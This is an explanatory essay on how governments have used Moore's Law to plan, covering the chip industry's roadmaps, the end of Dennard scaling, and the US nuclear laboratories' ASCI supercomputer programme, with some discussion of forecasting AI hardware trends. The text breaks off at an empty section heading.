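# Moore's Law in government planning, and its limits as a model for forecasting AI

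## What Moore's Law says and how a trend becomes a plan

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate, which a 1975 revision put at about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. Moore fitted a line to a few years of data and extended it, so his law is a trend extrapolation rather than a law of nature. The trend held for decades, partly because the chip industry wrote roadmaps around it, and people outside the industry came to use it as a timetable.

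Governments also used Moore's Law. Officials who buy supercomputers, restrict the export of fast machines or choose encryption key lengths must plan for computers that do not yet exist. A steady doubling lets them roughly estimate how much computing power they or their adversaries will have, and when. More recently, researchers have looked for a comparable trend in artificial intelligence (AI).

### Moore's forecast and its revision

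*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), a four-page magazine article, used manufacturing costs to predict how many components an integrated circuit would hold. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon that carries many components, such as transistors and resistors. Adding components at first makes each one cheaper, because they share one package. Past a certain number, more of the finished chips are faulty and the cost per component rises again. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components, which changes over time. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and wrote that it had been growing at "roughly a factor of two per year". He saw no reason to expect the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

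Moore had little data. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that he drew his line through five points, for the years 1959 to 1964. But he also looked for anything that might stop the growth. With the manufacturing tolerances of the day, 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making every component work, and he argued that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area. He was more careful about the longer term, calling the rate "a bit more uncertain". According to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, he later said that he had only wanted to convey that the technology had a future, and had not expected the figures to hold very precisely.

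Moore's 1965 predictions held well. Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had roughly doubled every year. He attributed the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, to three causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines on the silicon for a factor of 32, which together make 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", which Mollick (2006) explains as designing circuits that use more of the chip's space, without any advance in manufacturing.

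Cleverness had contributed the most, but most of its gains had already been made. One kind of memory chip already packed its components almost as tightly as the silicon allowed, and Moore expected at most another factor of four from better packing. He saw no similar limit for chip size or line width. With only those two causes left, he suggested, the rate might slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His own figures imply a slightly faster rate, since the two had together produced 640-fold growth over 16 years, which is a doubling about every 21 months.

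Moore also changed what he counted between the two papers, from the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest, in 1965, to the number on the most complex chips, in 1975. Intel's *Press Kit* still reflects the original focus on cost, defining the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

### Components, speed and price

People use the name "Moore's Law" for three different quantities. The first is the number of components on a chip, which Moore wrote about. The second is computing speed, often given in FLOP/s, or FLOPs per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The third is price-performance, the amount of computing one dollar buys.

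Component counts and chip speed are easy to confuse because they usually rose together until about the mid-2000s. Smaller transistors used proportionately less power, a rule engineers call Dennard scaling, so chips could run faster without overheating. The popular version of the law, with a doubling every 18 months, comes from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was talking about speed. Moore kept to 24 months for components.

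Two processors from the American chip designer NVIDIA, the P100 from 2016 and the GB300 from 2025, show how much the growth rates of these quantities can differ. NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016) lists 15.3 billion transistors for the P100, and NVIDIA gives 208 billion for the GB300. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, which gives it about 37 times the performance per dollar. The doubling times below are based on these figures over nine years.

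| Quantity | Growth, P100 to GB300 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Components | about 14 times | 2.4 years |
| Speed | about 200 times | 1.2 years |
| Price-performance | about 37 times | 1.7 years |

An official who used the component count to forecast speed would have guessed too low by a factor of about 15. Much of the gap comes from design. After the P100, NVIDIA began adding circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction, which suits AI work.

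Even these figures depend on choices about what to count. The GB300 is two pieces of silicon joined to work as one processor, and the component count on each piece rose less than sevenfold. Epoch AI's speeds are peak values from specification sheets, adjusted for the precision of the numbers the chip handles, and real programs often run well below them. Its prices cover buying the processor but not the electricity to run it. The GB300 draws up to 1,400 watts, while the P100 draws at most 300.

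Components can also improve faster than the computers built from them. *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, an essay from the late 1990s, put the growth in chip density at 1.6-fold a year in 1997, while the prices of complete computers improved by only about 20% a year because packaging and distribution had fixed costs. Over ten years, those rates would make chips 110 times as dense but reduce computer prices only to about a tenth, so a ministry with a fixed budget for computers needed to plan around the price trend.

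### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that grows steadily has a doubling time, the time it takes to double. Its growth over any period is then

growth factor = 2^(time / doubling time)

with both times in the same unit. Ten years at a doubling time of two years makes five doublings, or a factor of 32.

| Doubling time | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
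| 12 months | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |
| 18 months | about 10 | about 102 | about 10,000 | about 1 million |
| 24 months | about 6 | 32 | 1,024 | about 33,000 |

A forecaster who assumes that computing doubles every 18 months when it actually doubles every 24 will expect about three times too much computing after ten years, and 32 times too much after thirty. Moore's own revision of the doubling time has the same effect. An official in 1965 who projected yearly doubling to 1995 would have predicted a billionfold increase. With yearly doubling until 1975 and doubling every two years after that, the increase by 1995 is about a millionfold, and it reaches a billionfold in 2015.

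Good measurement reduces the uncertainty in a forecast but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI finds that the price-performance of the AI chips sold since 2023 has grown by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Over ten years, 49% a year compounds to a factor of about 54, while the ends of the interval compound to about 22 and 159. Growth was also uneven. Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips. A date forecast from the smooth trend line can therefore be wrong by a year or more even when the long-run rate is right.

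Planners often want a date, and for that they turn the formula round:

time = doubling time × log₂(growth needed)

where log₂ is the number of doublings that make up the growth. Errors behave more gently here. Someone who underestimates the need by half gets a date that is too early by one doubling time, usually a year or two. An error in the doubling time stretches or shrinks the whole wait in proportion, so that a thousandfold increase takes 10, 15 or 20 years at the three rates in the table.

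### From a trend to a plan

An official who wants to use such a trend first states the need as an amount of computing at a given price. The formula then gives the date at which the trend reaches that level. The official's next step depends on whether that date is acceptable.

Suppose an agency needs 100 times the computing its yearly budget now buys, and price-performance doubles every two years. At that rate, the same budget will buy enough computing in a little over 13 years. If the need is not urgent, the agency can save a good deal of money by waiting. If it must have the machine in seven years, price-performance will have improved by a factor of about 11, and the agency will have to make up the remaining factor of nine by spending more or paying for better designs. Either way, the budget office can use the extrapolation to estimate how much of the increase will come from ordinary commercial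 progress, at no extra cost to the agency.

Regulators can use Moore's Law to estimate when a rule will go out of date. A rule that restricts computers above a certain speed, or accepts an encryption key as safe, depends on most people not having computers that fast or powerful enough to break the key. If the limit is 16 times the speed of an ordinary machine and speed doubles every two years, ordinary machines will reach it in eight years. The regulator can write that date into the rule as an expiry or review date. If speed doubles every 18 months instead, the rule lasts only six years, and an official who hasn't noticed the difference will be defending a limit that office computers already exceed.

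In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, said that a person in the 1960s who knew Moore's Law would last could have predicted the internet and smartphones, and would have been "ready to make 30 and 40 year long investments in basic science". Arden Koehler, his interviewer, objected that the trend predicts only cheaper computation, not smartphones. Hernandez answered that people could look at a computer the size of a warehouse, ask when the same power would fit on a desk or in a pocket, and read the date off the curve. By his account, people at DARPA, the US military's research agency, did reason in roughly this way. He added that the rate matters enormously, because it determines whether the pocket computer is 20 or 30 years away, or 500 or 1,000.

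Koehler's objection seems only partly answered. The curve can predict when enough computing will fit in a pocket, but somebody still has to think of the phone. The word "knew" is a larger difficulty. In the interview, Hernandez describes Moore's Law as a trend in computing per dollar, and the person in his example is certain that it will continue. In 1965, Moore had five data points for a different quantity, and he vouched for the trend only ten years ahead. Hernandez's remark is therefore a good estimate of how valuable the knowledge would have been, but it doesn't show that anyone could have had it at the time. Testing the extrapolation on past technologies is one way to find out.

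### Why the early data cannot show the end

Growth that doubles at a fixed rate forever is exponential. Real growth usually meets a limit, and a common description of that is the S-shaped or logistic curve, which rises ever faster at first, then slows and flattens under a ceiling:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the time when the quantity reaches half of K. Well before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 beside it, so the formula is approximately K·e^(r(t − t₀)), which is a plain exponential.

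When the quantity reaches a given fraction of its ceiling, it is below the pure exponential by that same fraction, and its growth rate has fallen by that fraction too. At 1% of the ceiling, the two curves differ by only 1%, far less than the scatter in most data on technology. But the halfway point, where growth has dropped to half its early rate, is then fewer than seven doublings away, or about 13 years for a trend that doubles every two years. A planner could therefore fit an exponential closely to past data and still see growth flatten well before the end of a 20-year programme.

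More data of the same kind does not help much in predicting a bend in the curve until the bend has begun. Knowing what produces the growth can help, as Moore's 1975 paper illustrates. The curve showed a steady yearly doubling and no sign of a change, but Moore foresaw the slowdown because he had separated the growth into its causes and found that one of them was close to its limit. Hernandez made a related point in the interview, that Moore's Law consists of many S-curves, each of which flattened and was replaced by something new. On that view, the long exponential lasts as long as engineers keep finding the next curve. The past record is evidence that they have done so, but it does not guarantee that they will do so again.

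Any plan that rests on such a trend raises four questions: what people measured and whether it was what the plan needed, what drove the trend, what the planners assumed about its rate and how long it would last, and what happened.

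## The chip industry's roadmaps, which helped keep the trend going

By the early 1990s, hundreds of engineers from chip companies, universities and government were meeting every few years to extend Moore's Law 15 years ahead and work out what would have to be invented to stay on the trend. The US government paid for some of the research that followed and used the results to decide what else to fund. Officials who planned around Moore's Law were therefore relying on a trend that the industry was, to some extent, planning.

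### SEMATECH and its federal money

In 1985, Japan overtook the United States as the world's leading chip producer. Several American chip and computer companies responded in August 1987 by founding SEMATECH, a consortium for research on chip manufacturing. In December, Congress agreed to help pay for it, partly because advanced weapons needed chips that the country might soon have to buy abroad.

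GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, sets out the terms. The government would give about $100 million a year for five years, and DARPA would oversee the money. The member companies paid at least half of the budget and chose the research. An earlier GAO report, *Federal Research* (1991), counted 14 members, which together had about 80% of US chipmaking capacity.

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, building and using a factory to demonstrate advanced methods. In 1989, an internal study found that its members intended to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their own advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH then shifted money towards those suppliers, and by 1991 about 48% of its budget went to outside research, mostly contracts to improve existing machines or develop the next ones. The shift made sense because chipmakers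 can't produce a new generation of chips until suppliers sell the machines to make it.

The results are harder to judge. SEMATECH had set out to regain world leadership in manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO expected American companies only to match Japan in equipment by then, and reported that Japanese factories would still have lower costs because more of their chips worked. SEMATECH's final report to the Defense Department, *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, claims that the United States had regained the lead by 1992. SEMATECH's board voted in July 1994 to continue without federal money, and according to DARPA's *SEMATECH* the consortium was managing without annual government funding by 1997. It is uncertain how much of the recovery SEMATECH caused. The National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) found only three reasonably rigorous studies of the consortium's effects.

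### How a roadmap worked

SEMATECH's founders held planning workshops in 1987 and 1988 that produced the industry's first roadmaps. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes what came next from the perspective of SEMATECH insiders. In April 1991, a federal advisory committee and the White House science office brought nearly 100 people together to discuss whether American companies could get one chip generation ahead of the forecasts by 2000. Most of the industry thought this was technically possible but was less sure it would be profitable. The committee then asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, to take over the work, and the association put Gordon Moore in charge. About 200 people met in Texas in November 1992 and agreed on the first 15-year national roadmap. New editions followed in 1994 and 1997.

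Each edition began with a table of targets for the whole industry. The main one was feature size, roughly the width of the finest repeated lines on a chip, which the planners expected to fall by about 30% with each generation. This halves the area of each component, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5. The 1994 planners assumed that the number of components on a chip would quadruple every three years, a doubling every 18 months rather than Moore's 24. Many experts doubted that the industry could keep this up, but as Spencer and Seidel put it, "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon", so the committee kept assuming that the trend would continue.

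Working groups for lithography (printing the circuit pattern with light), wiring, packaging and other parts of the process then calculated what each part would need to meet the targets. They also had to stay within budgets. In 1992, for example, the planners allotted lithography 35% of the cost of processing a silicon wafer, the disc from which a factory cuts its chips.

The third edition, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997), shows that manufacturing methods were less certain for each later generation of chips. Factories were already making chips with 250-nanometre features. Companies had chosen their methods for 180 nanometres, due in 1999, and were settling on a light source for 150 nanometres, due in 2001. For 130 nanometres, due in 2003, researchers were still testing whether any of several rival techniques would work. For 100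 nanometres, due in 2006, and smaller sizes, many parts of the process had no known solution.

The roadmaps marked these differences by colour. According to Solid State Technology, a trade magazine, white cells in the tables meant that solutions existed, yellow that researchers were pursuing them, and red that nobody knew of any. A company that made lithography machines could look up how fine a line its customers would want in 2003, how much they could afford to pay for it, and whether its competitors had a solution yet. The 1997 edition also gave dates for larger wafers, 1999 for 300 millimetres and 2009 for 450 millimetres.

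By then the industry had factories and suppliers all over the world, and in 1998 the association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join. The result was the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*, full revisions appeared in odd-numbered years until 2013.

The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) says it answers the question of what the industry would have to develop to "stay on Moore's Law". Engineers called the red areas in its tables the "Red Brick Wall", and most of them began within five years. The roadmap also warned that some readers took every number in the tables as certain to happen, whatever its colour, and called this "a serious mistake".

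### Whether Moore's Law fulfilled itself

Moore's Law could be a self-fulfilling forecast because making a new generation of chips takes machines and materials from many companies, which all have to be ready at about the same time. A supplier that is ready too early has no customers, and one that is late delays everybody else. A shared target date lets them all invest with some confidence that the others will be ready.

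There is good evidence that companies used the roadmap in this way. Paolo Gargini of Intel, who chaired the roadmap committee, told Solid State Technology that its long-range projections had become an important source of information for equipment and materials suppliers. SEMATECH made the roadmap its strategic plan, and the US government used it to help set its priorities for chip research.

Companies also tried to beat the roadmap's dates. The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote in 1997 that leading companies treated the figures as "a set of targets that needs to be achieved ahead of schedule". It expected many of the figures to be out of date within two or three years, and counted this as a success. For every chip generation that appears in both editions, the 1997 edition set the date at least a year earlier than the 1994 edition had.

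| Feature size | Date in the 1994 edition | Date in the 1997 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometres | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nanometres | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nanometres | 2004 | 2003 |
| 100 nanometres | 2007 | 2006 |
| 70 nanometres | 2010 | 2009 |

The planners kept revising the dates in their roadmaps. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reproduces tables in which they expected 45-nanometre features by 2010. The 1994 roadmap had forecast 70-nanometre features for that year.

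This shows that companies tried to beat the roadmap, but not that they would have been slower without it. The association itself attributed the acceleration to the rapid growth of the chip market. The doubling had also been going on for about three decades when the first national roadmap appeared, so the roadmaps cannot have started it. More plausibly, they may have kept it going as the work became too expensive for any one company to do alone.

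The targets also had to be physically possible. In the mid-1990s, Spencer and Seidel saw no major physical obstacle for the next 15 to 20 years. The planners did not always know how engineers would meet the targets. In the 1997 edition, they expected chipmakers to need a completely different way to print patterns as features approached 100 nanometres. Engineers instead kept printing with the same light at sizes well below that, partly by putting water between the lens and the wafer.

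Meeting the targets also depended on revenue from customers. Chip sales had grown by about 15% a year for three and a half decades, so sales of each generation funded the development of the next. A target that did not make commercial sense could fail despite being in the roadmap, as with the 450-millimetre wafers that were due in 2009 but never went into commercial production.

### The research needed for each doubling

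The doubling also took more and more research. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the growth of a technology as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that a pay rise doesn't look like extra research. If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. The paper finds that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

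The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study, reports that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years to keep chips on the same trend. If it had held its effort constant and productivity had still fallen at that rate, a two-year doubling time would have grown to four years within about a decade. This estimate probably overstates the slowdown, because a slower industry would also have used up its easy ideas more slowly.

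The trend in component counts looked steady because the industry kept spending more to maintain it. A planner looking only at the counts would have missed that spending. Anyone who extended the trend was also forecasting, usually without noticing, that research budgets would keep growing.

### Dennard scaling and the end of rising clock speeds

In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out that smaller transistors could run faster without overheating if engineers reduced the voltage in proportion to the transistor's dimensions. For example, if they shrank every dimension to 0.7 of its former size, they would also reduce the voltage to 0.7 of its former level.

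1. The transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. It holds less charge and the charge has less far to travel, so it switches in 0.7 of the time. The chip's clock, which sets the pace of its operations, can run about 1.4 times as fast.
3. The energy for each switch depends on the transistor's capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls to 0.7 and the square of the voltage to about 0.5, so the energy falls to about a third.
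4. Power is energy per switch multiplied by switches per second. A third of the energy at 1.4 times the speed comes to about half the power.
5. Twice as many transistors at half the power each produce the same heat per unit of area as before.

Each generation therefore gave chipmakers twice the transistors and a 40% faster clock, with no extra heat to remove from the same area of chip.

By the mid-2000s, chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage much from one generation to the next. A transistor is a switch that turns on above a certain threshold voltage. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they must also lower the threshold, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns fully off, and the current that leaks through it grows roughly tenfold for each tenth of a volt taken off the threshold. The layer of insulation inside the transistor was also becoming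 so thin that electrons could pass straight through it. The Semiconductor Industry Association had warned of this in 1997, as the layer approached two nanometres.

The table shows what this does to a single generation, with 1 meaning no change.

| After shrinking to 0.7 | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
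| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Heat per unit of area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

With the voltage fixed, faster clocks would have doubled the heat in every generation. Even at a constant clock speed, the heat would have risen by about 40% per generation unless engineers left part of the chip idle or found savings elsewhere. Chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Extra cores help only when programmers can divide the work among them, so programs no longer ran much faster just because the computer was new.

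The roadmap planners did not foresee how abruptly this would happen. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*, clock speeds had doubled nearly every 18 months from the late 1980s until 2002. The 2001 roadmap projected slower growth, from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007 (a doubling every three years), and still slower growth after that. Kahng reproduces its later projections of 11.5 GHz for 2010, 19.3 GHz for 2013 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, predicted even faster growth, to 30 GHz by 2010.

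In fact, the magazine Asterisk reported in 2023 that clock speeds had been flat since 2004. Most desktop processors on sale in 2016 ran at about 3.5 to 4 GHz, so the 2001 forecast for that year was seven or eight times too high, even though it assumed less than half the historical rate of growth. Shorter forecasts did better. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* notes that processors were reaching 2.1 GHz in 2001, just as the 1999 edition had forecast. That edition forecast 4.15 GHz for 2005, when Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 GHz. Companies had probably already designed, or at least planned, many of the chips that a two-year forecast covered.

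Some readers treated the long-range targets as if they had already been met. In his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the futurist Ray Kurzweil used the roadmap's figures as the data for 2001 to 2016 in his chart "Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic", so much of the chart's smooth upward line was the industry's own forecast.

The failure also bears on whether Moore's Law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. Clock speeds appeared in the same roadmaps as feature sizes, and the same companies had the same reasons to beat the targets. Feature sizes kept shrinking, but clock speeds stopped rising. Published targets evidently helped companies coordinate on improvements that physics allowed, but they could not keep clock speeds rising once companies could no longer lower the voltage.

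### The end of the roadmap and the state of chip scaling

The planners gradually lowered their expectations. The 2007 edition allowed clock speeds to grow by at most 25% per generation. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2005) reported that the roadmap's experts expected transistor shrinking to reach the limits of standard chip technology around 2020. AnandTech's *Looking to the Future* reviewed the last international roadmap, which came out in 2016. The engineering society IEEE publishes its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. IEEE (2022) expected rapid shrinking to continue for another five years and aimed for processors to start stacking transistors in layers in 2025.

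Whether Moore's Law still holds depends on the measure. Asterisk found in 2023 that the density of components on the best available chips was still growing exponentially. But Moore was originally concerned with the cost of each transistor, and Asterisk reported industry estimates that this cost stopped falling in 2011 and had since risen back to about its 2005 level.

The heads of the chip companies disagreed as well. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA declared Moore's Law dead in 2022. Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief executive, insisted it was alive, although he conceded in 2023 that the doubling was taking closer to three years. Both companies had a commercial interest in the question. NVIDIA makes its money from chip design and pays other companies to manufacture its chips, while Intel was trying to attract customers to its own factories.

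From the P100 to the 2025 GB300, the NVIDIA processors compared earlier, the number of transistors doubled about every 2.4 years, close to Moore's rate. Counting only one of the GB300's two pieces of silicon, it doubled about every 3.3 years. The slower rate somewhat understates what factories could do, because NVIDIA did not use the densest manufacturing process available in 2025. Still, a good part of the recent growth has come from joining pieces of silicon together, which gives a buyer more transistors but does not make each one smaller or cheaper.

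Price-performance slowed as well, at least for a time. Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, found that a tenfold fall in the price of computing had taken about four years in earlier decades but was then taking about twelve. Price-performance was therefore doubling every 3.6 years instead of every 1.2. She called the result tentative because sources gave conflicting prices and speeds, and errors that hardly matter over fifty years can obscure a five-year trend. AI chips have improved faster since. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has risen 49% a year for those sold since 2023, a rate at which a tenfold improvement takes a little under six years.

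After inflation, a dollar spent on the GB300 buys roughly 2.5 times as many transistors as a dollar spent on the P100 did. If transistors per dollar had doubled every two years, the increase would have been more than twentyfold. Most of the 37-fold rise in performance per dollar between the two processors therefore seems to have come from better design, the source of growth that Moore had expected to run out first. This comparison uses selling prices, which include memory and NVIDIA's profit, so it can't settle whether manufacturing costs per transistor fell.

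## Supercomputers for the US nuclear laboratories, from one teraflop to an exaflop

In the mid-1990s, the US Department of Energy calculated that at the ordinary pace of progress in computing, the machines it needed would arrive several years too late. It paid the industry to go faster and got the machines roughly on time. About fifteen years later, it set out to buy a computer ten thousand times as fast as its original target, which arrived about four years later than first planned.

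Each unit of supercomputer speed is a thousand times the one before. A gigaFLOP/s is a billion operations a second, and the next units are the teraFLOP/s, petaFLOP/s and exaFLOP/s.

### The 1994 estimate of need

The United States carried out its last underground nuclear test in September 1992. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, still had to tell the president every year whether the warheads were safe and would work. The Department of Energy decided to rely on simulation, checked against old test data and non-nuclear experiments. The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) was to supply the computers and the programs. Livermore commissioned the initiative's official history, *Delivering Insight* (2009), from Larzelere, a former ASCI manager. The book is detailed and useful, but Larzelere was not a neutral judge of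 whether the programme succeeded.

In 1994, Randy Christensen and Charlie McMillan of Livermore estimated how fast a computer the laboratories would need. They considered "boost", in which a little fusion fuel strengthens the fission reaction in a weapon's primary, the first stage of the explosion. Larzelere reproduces their reasoning.

1. A two-dimensional simulation with enough detail took 500 hours on a Cray Y-MP, a leading supercomputer of the time.
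2. A two-dimensional model treats the weapon as symmetrical, which an ageing weapon may not be. Going to three dimensions multiplies the work by 1,000, to 500,000 hours.
3. The existing programs contained correction factors fitted to nuclear tests. Replacing those with better physics multiplies the work by about 100, to 50 million hours.
4. An analyst should have the answer in about 100 hours, or four days, while still remembering the question. That takes the equivalent of 500,000 Crays.
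5. Each Cray had a peak speed of 333 megaFLOP/s, so the total is about 167 teraFLOP/s.

The other two laboratories checked the figure independently. After allowing for more efficient programming, ASCI set its goal at 100 teraFLOP/s. Christensen and McMillan also predicted that simulations at that speed would be fine enough to rule out rough arithmetic as the cause of an odd result. When a coarser simulation gives an odd result, nobody can tell whether the arithmetic or the physics is at fault.

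The source presents this as a rough estimate. The two largest factors are round numbers, and it says further research should push the need up in some places and down in others, and that "hopefully they will balance each other out". The four-day run was also a choice. Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998), a trade report on government computing, gave the department's limit as one or two weeks per simulation. The same arithmetic gives 99 teraFLOP/s for a one-week run and about 50 for a two-week run. Cutting the run from two weeks to four days takes less than two doublings of speed, or about two and a half years if speed doubles every 18 months.

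### The deadline and the gap

The department was in a hurry because its weapons and the people who had tested them were getting old. According to Science & Technology Review's *A New Day Dawns in Supercomputing* (2000), published by Livermore, almost every US weapon system would be at least 20 years old, the typical design lifetime, by 2004. Most of the scientists and engineers from the testing era would also have reached retirement age by then, and the laboratories wanted them to judge whether the simulations looked right. Nobody knew how quickly the weapons would deteriorate, but the retirements were predictable, and ASCI's planners set themselves a ten-year deadline.

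In February 1998, President Clinton announced the target of 100 teraFLOP/s by 2004, according to Route Fifty's *Energy shoots for 100 teraFLOPS by 2004*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASCI) Program Plan* for fiscal year 2001 moved the date to 2005.

In November 1994, the fastest computer in the world was a Fujitsu machine at Japan's National Aerospace Laboratory, which ran at 170 gigaFLOP/s. The goal was 588 times as fast, which is about 9.2 doublings.

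| Doubling time | Wait for 9.2 doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 13.8 years | 2008 |
| 24 months | 18.4 years | 2013 |

Under either version of Moore's Law, the computer would have come too late. ASCI's managers made the same point with a graph they called the "Curve", which appeared in a 1995 draft of the programme plan and in presentations for years afterwards. One line, labelled "Status Quo", followed Moore's Law, and the other showed the faster pace ASCI needed. The managers used the extrapolation to work out how much progress they would have to pay for.

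### Buying ahead of the trend

Mark Seager, who led Livermore's work on the machines, told Science & Technology Review that ASCI could not wait for faster processors, so it would link thousands of ordinary ones, "basically just like the PC on your desk". Mass-market processors were cheap because other people had already paid to develop them. The hard parts were the software and the network connecting the processors.

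In January 1995, Gil Weigand of the Department of Energy decided to buy the first machine, ASCI Red, although ASCI did not yet have a budget. It was to be a one-teraFLOP/s computer, bought for Sandia within two years. The department started with $15 million from another programme and signed a contract with Intel that September. Critics doubted that anyone could get thousands of processors to work usefully on one problem. One university computer scientist predicted that a teraFLOP/s machine would come by 1999, using a different design. Intel's machine, with 9,216 Pentium Pro processors, passed one teraFLOP/s at the factory in December 1996. If that prediction is a fair guide to what would have happened without ASCI, the programme gained two or three years.

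Speed also required money. ASCI's first budget, for fiscal 1996, was $85 million. Route Fifty reported that Clinton asked for $517 million for fiscal 1999. The department's 1995 estimate of $1.7 billion for the first five years had risen substantially by 1999.

Only about 15% of the budget went on buying large machines, according to *Requirements for ASCI* (Schwitters, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2003), a report by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. Much of the rest paid for new programs, because the old ones did their calculations one after another on a single processor or a few. Route Fifty's *Supercomputing's next frontier strains software* (1999) reported that ASCI was spending $100 million a year just to adapt such programs to thousands of processors. Moore's Law would not have reduced this cost, which arose because the department was getting its speed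 from more processors rather than better ones.

ASCI also paid companies to fill gaps in the technology. Its first PathForward contracts, described in Science & Technology Review's *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998), gave four American companies more than $50 million over four years to develop faster links between processors. In its announcement, the Department of Energy said that the companies' business plans already matched its goals, but that the work would not happen as quickly without its help. If both statements are true, they suggest that the department paid to get the technology sooner rather than to create something wholly new.

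The department also had to keep its suppliers in business. Nine computer companies attended an ASCI workshop in 1994, and within a year four had gone bankrupt or left the supercomputer market. Intel left after delivering Red. The managers responded by buying two kinds of machine at once, in case one failed. For the later machines, they asked manufacturers to design systems that ordinary customers might also want, then paid for larger versions. Contracts set firm minimum requirements but left many other specifications as targets, so a manufacturer could trade one against another when the technology fell short.

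### Planned and delivered speeds

The machines arrived close to schedule at first, but less so later. The table compares the early schedule in Dongarra's *U.S. Department of Energy's Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative* and the later plans with the delivered speeds and dates in the official history. All speeds are in teraFLOP/s. Linpack is a standard test in which a computer solves a large set of linear equations.

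| Machine | Planned peak speed and date | Delivered peak speed and date | Linpack speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (Sandia) | 1.8, end of 1996 | 1.8, June 1997 | 1.3 |
| Blue Pacific (Livermore) | 3, December 1998 | 3.8, early 1999 | 2.1 |
| White (Livermore) | 10, 2000 | 12.2, September 2000 | 7.3 |
| Q (Los Alamos) | 30, spring 2002 | 20.5, November 2002 | 13.9 |
| Purple (Livermore) | 100, end of 2004 | 92.8, October 2005 | 75.8 |
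| BlueGene/L (Livermore) | 360, under a 2002 contract | 367, October 2005 | 280.6 |

*DOE's "Ultra" Computer Reaches 1 Trillion Operations Per Second Milestone* (1996) described Red as on time and on budget. That was fair for the factory test, but Sandia did not have the whole machine running until June 1997. White beat its target. Q delivered only two-thirds of its planned speed and was at least several months late.

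Whether ASCI reached 100 teraFLOP/s depends on which machine is counted. Larzelere credits Purple with doing so, but his own appendix lists its peak as 92.8 teraFLOP/s. Purple was the direct successor to Blue Pacific and White, so the weapons programs moved to it easily. BlueGene/L was far above the target on any measure, but it suited only problems that programmers could divide among tens of thousands of processors. It was not part of the original plan, and Seager and a colleague came across the design in 2000 while visiting IBM to look at networks.

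Even so, the department reached, or very nearly reached, its goal of 100 teraFLOP/s in 2005. That was three years earlier than the 18-month version of Moore's Law would have predicted, and eight years earlier than the 24-month version.

From Red to Purple, peak speed rose about 52-fold in eight years. The number of processors grew by only a third, to 12,288, while each processor became about 39 times as fast, doubling about every 19 months. ASCI's main line of machines therefore got most of its growth in those years from the ordinary trend. Much of its lead over that trend came at the beginning. Red was eight times as fast as the 1994 record holder, whereas 18-month doubling would have given a factor of about three. BlueGene/L made the second jump, with 14 times as many processors as Red, each about 14 times as fast.

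### Peak speed and useful speed

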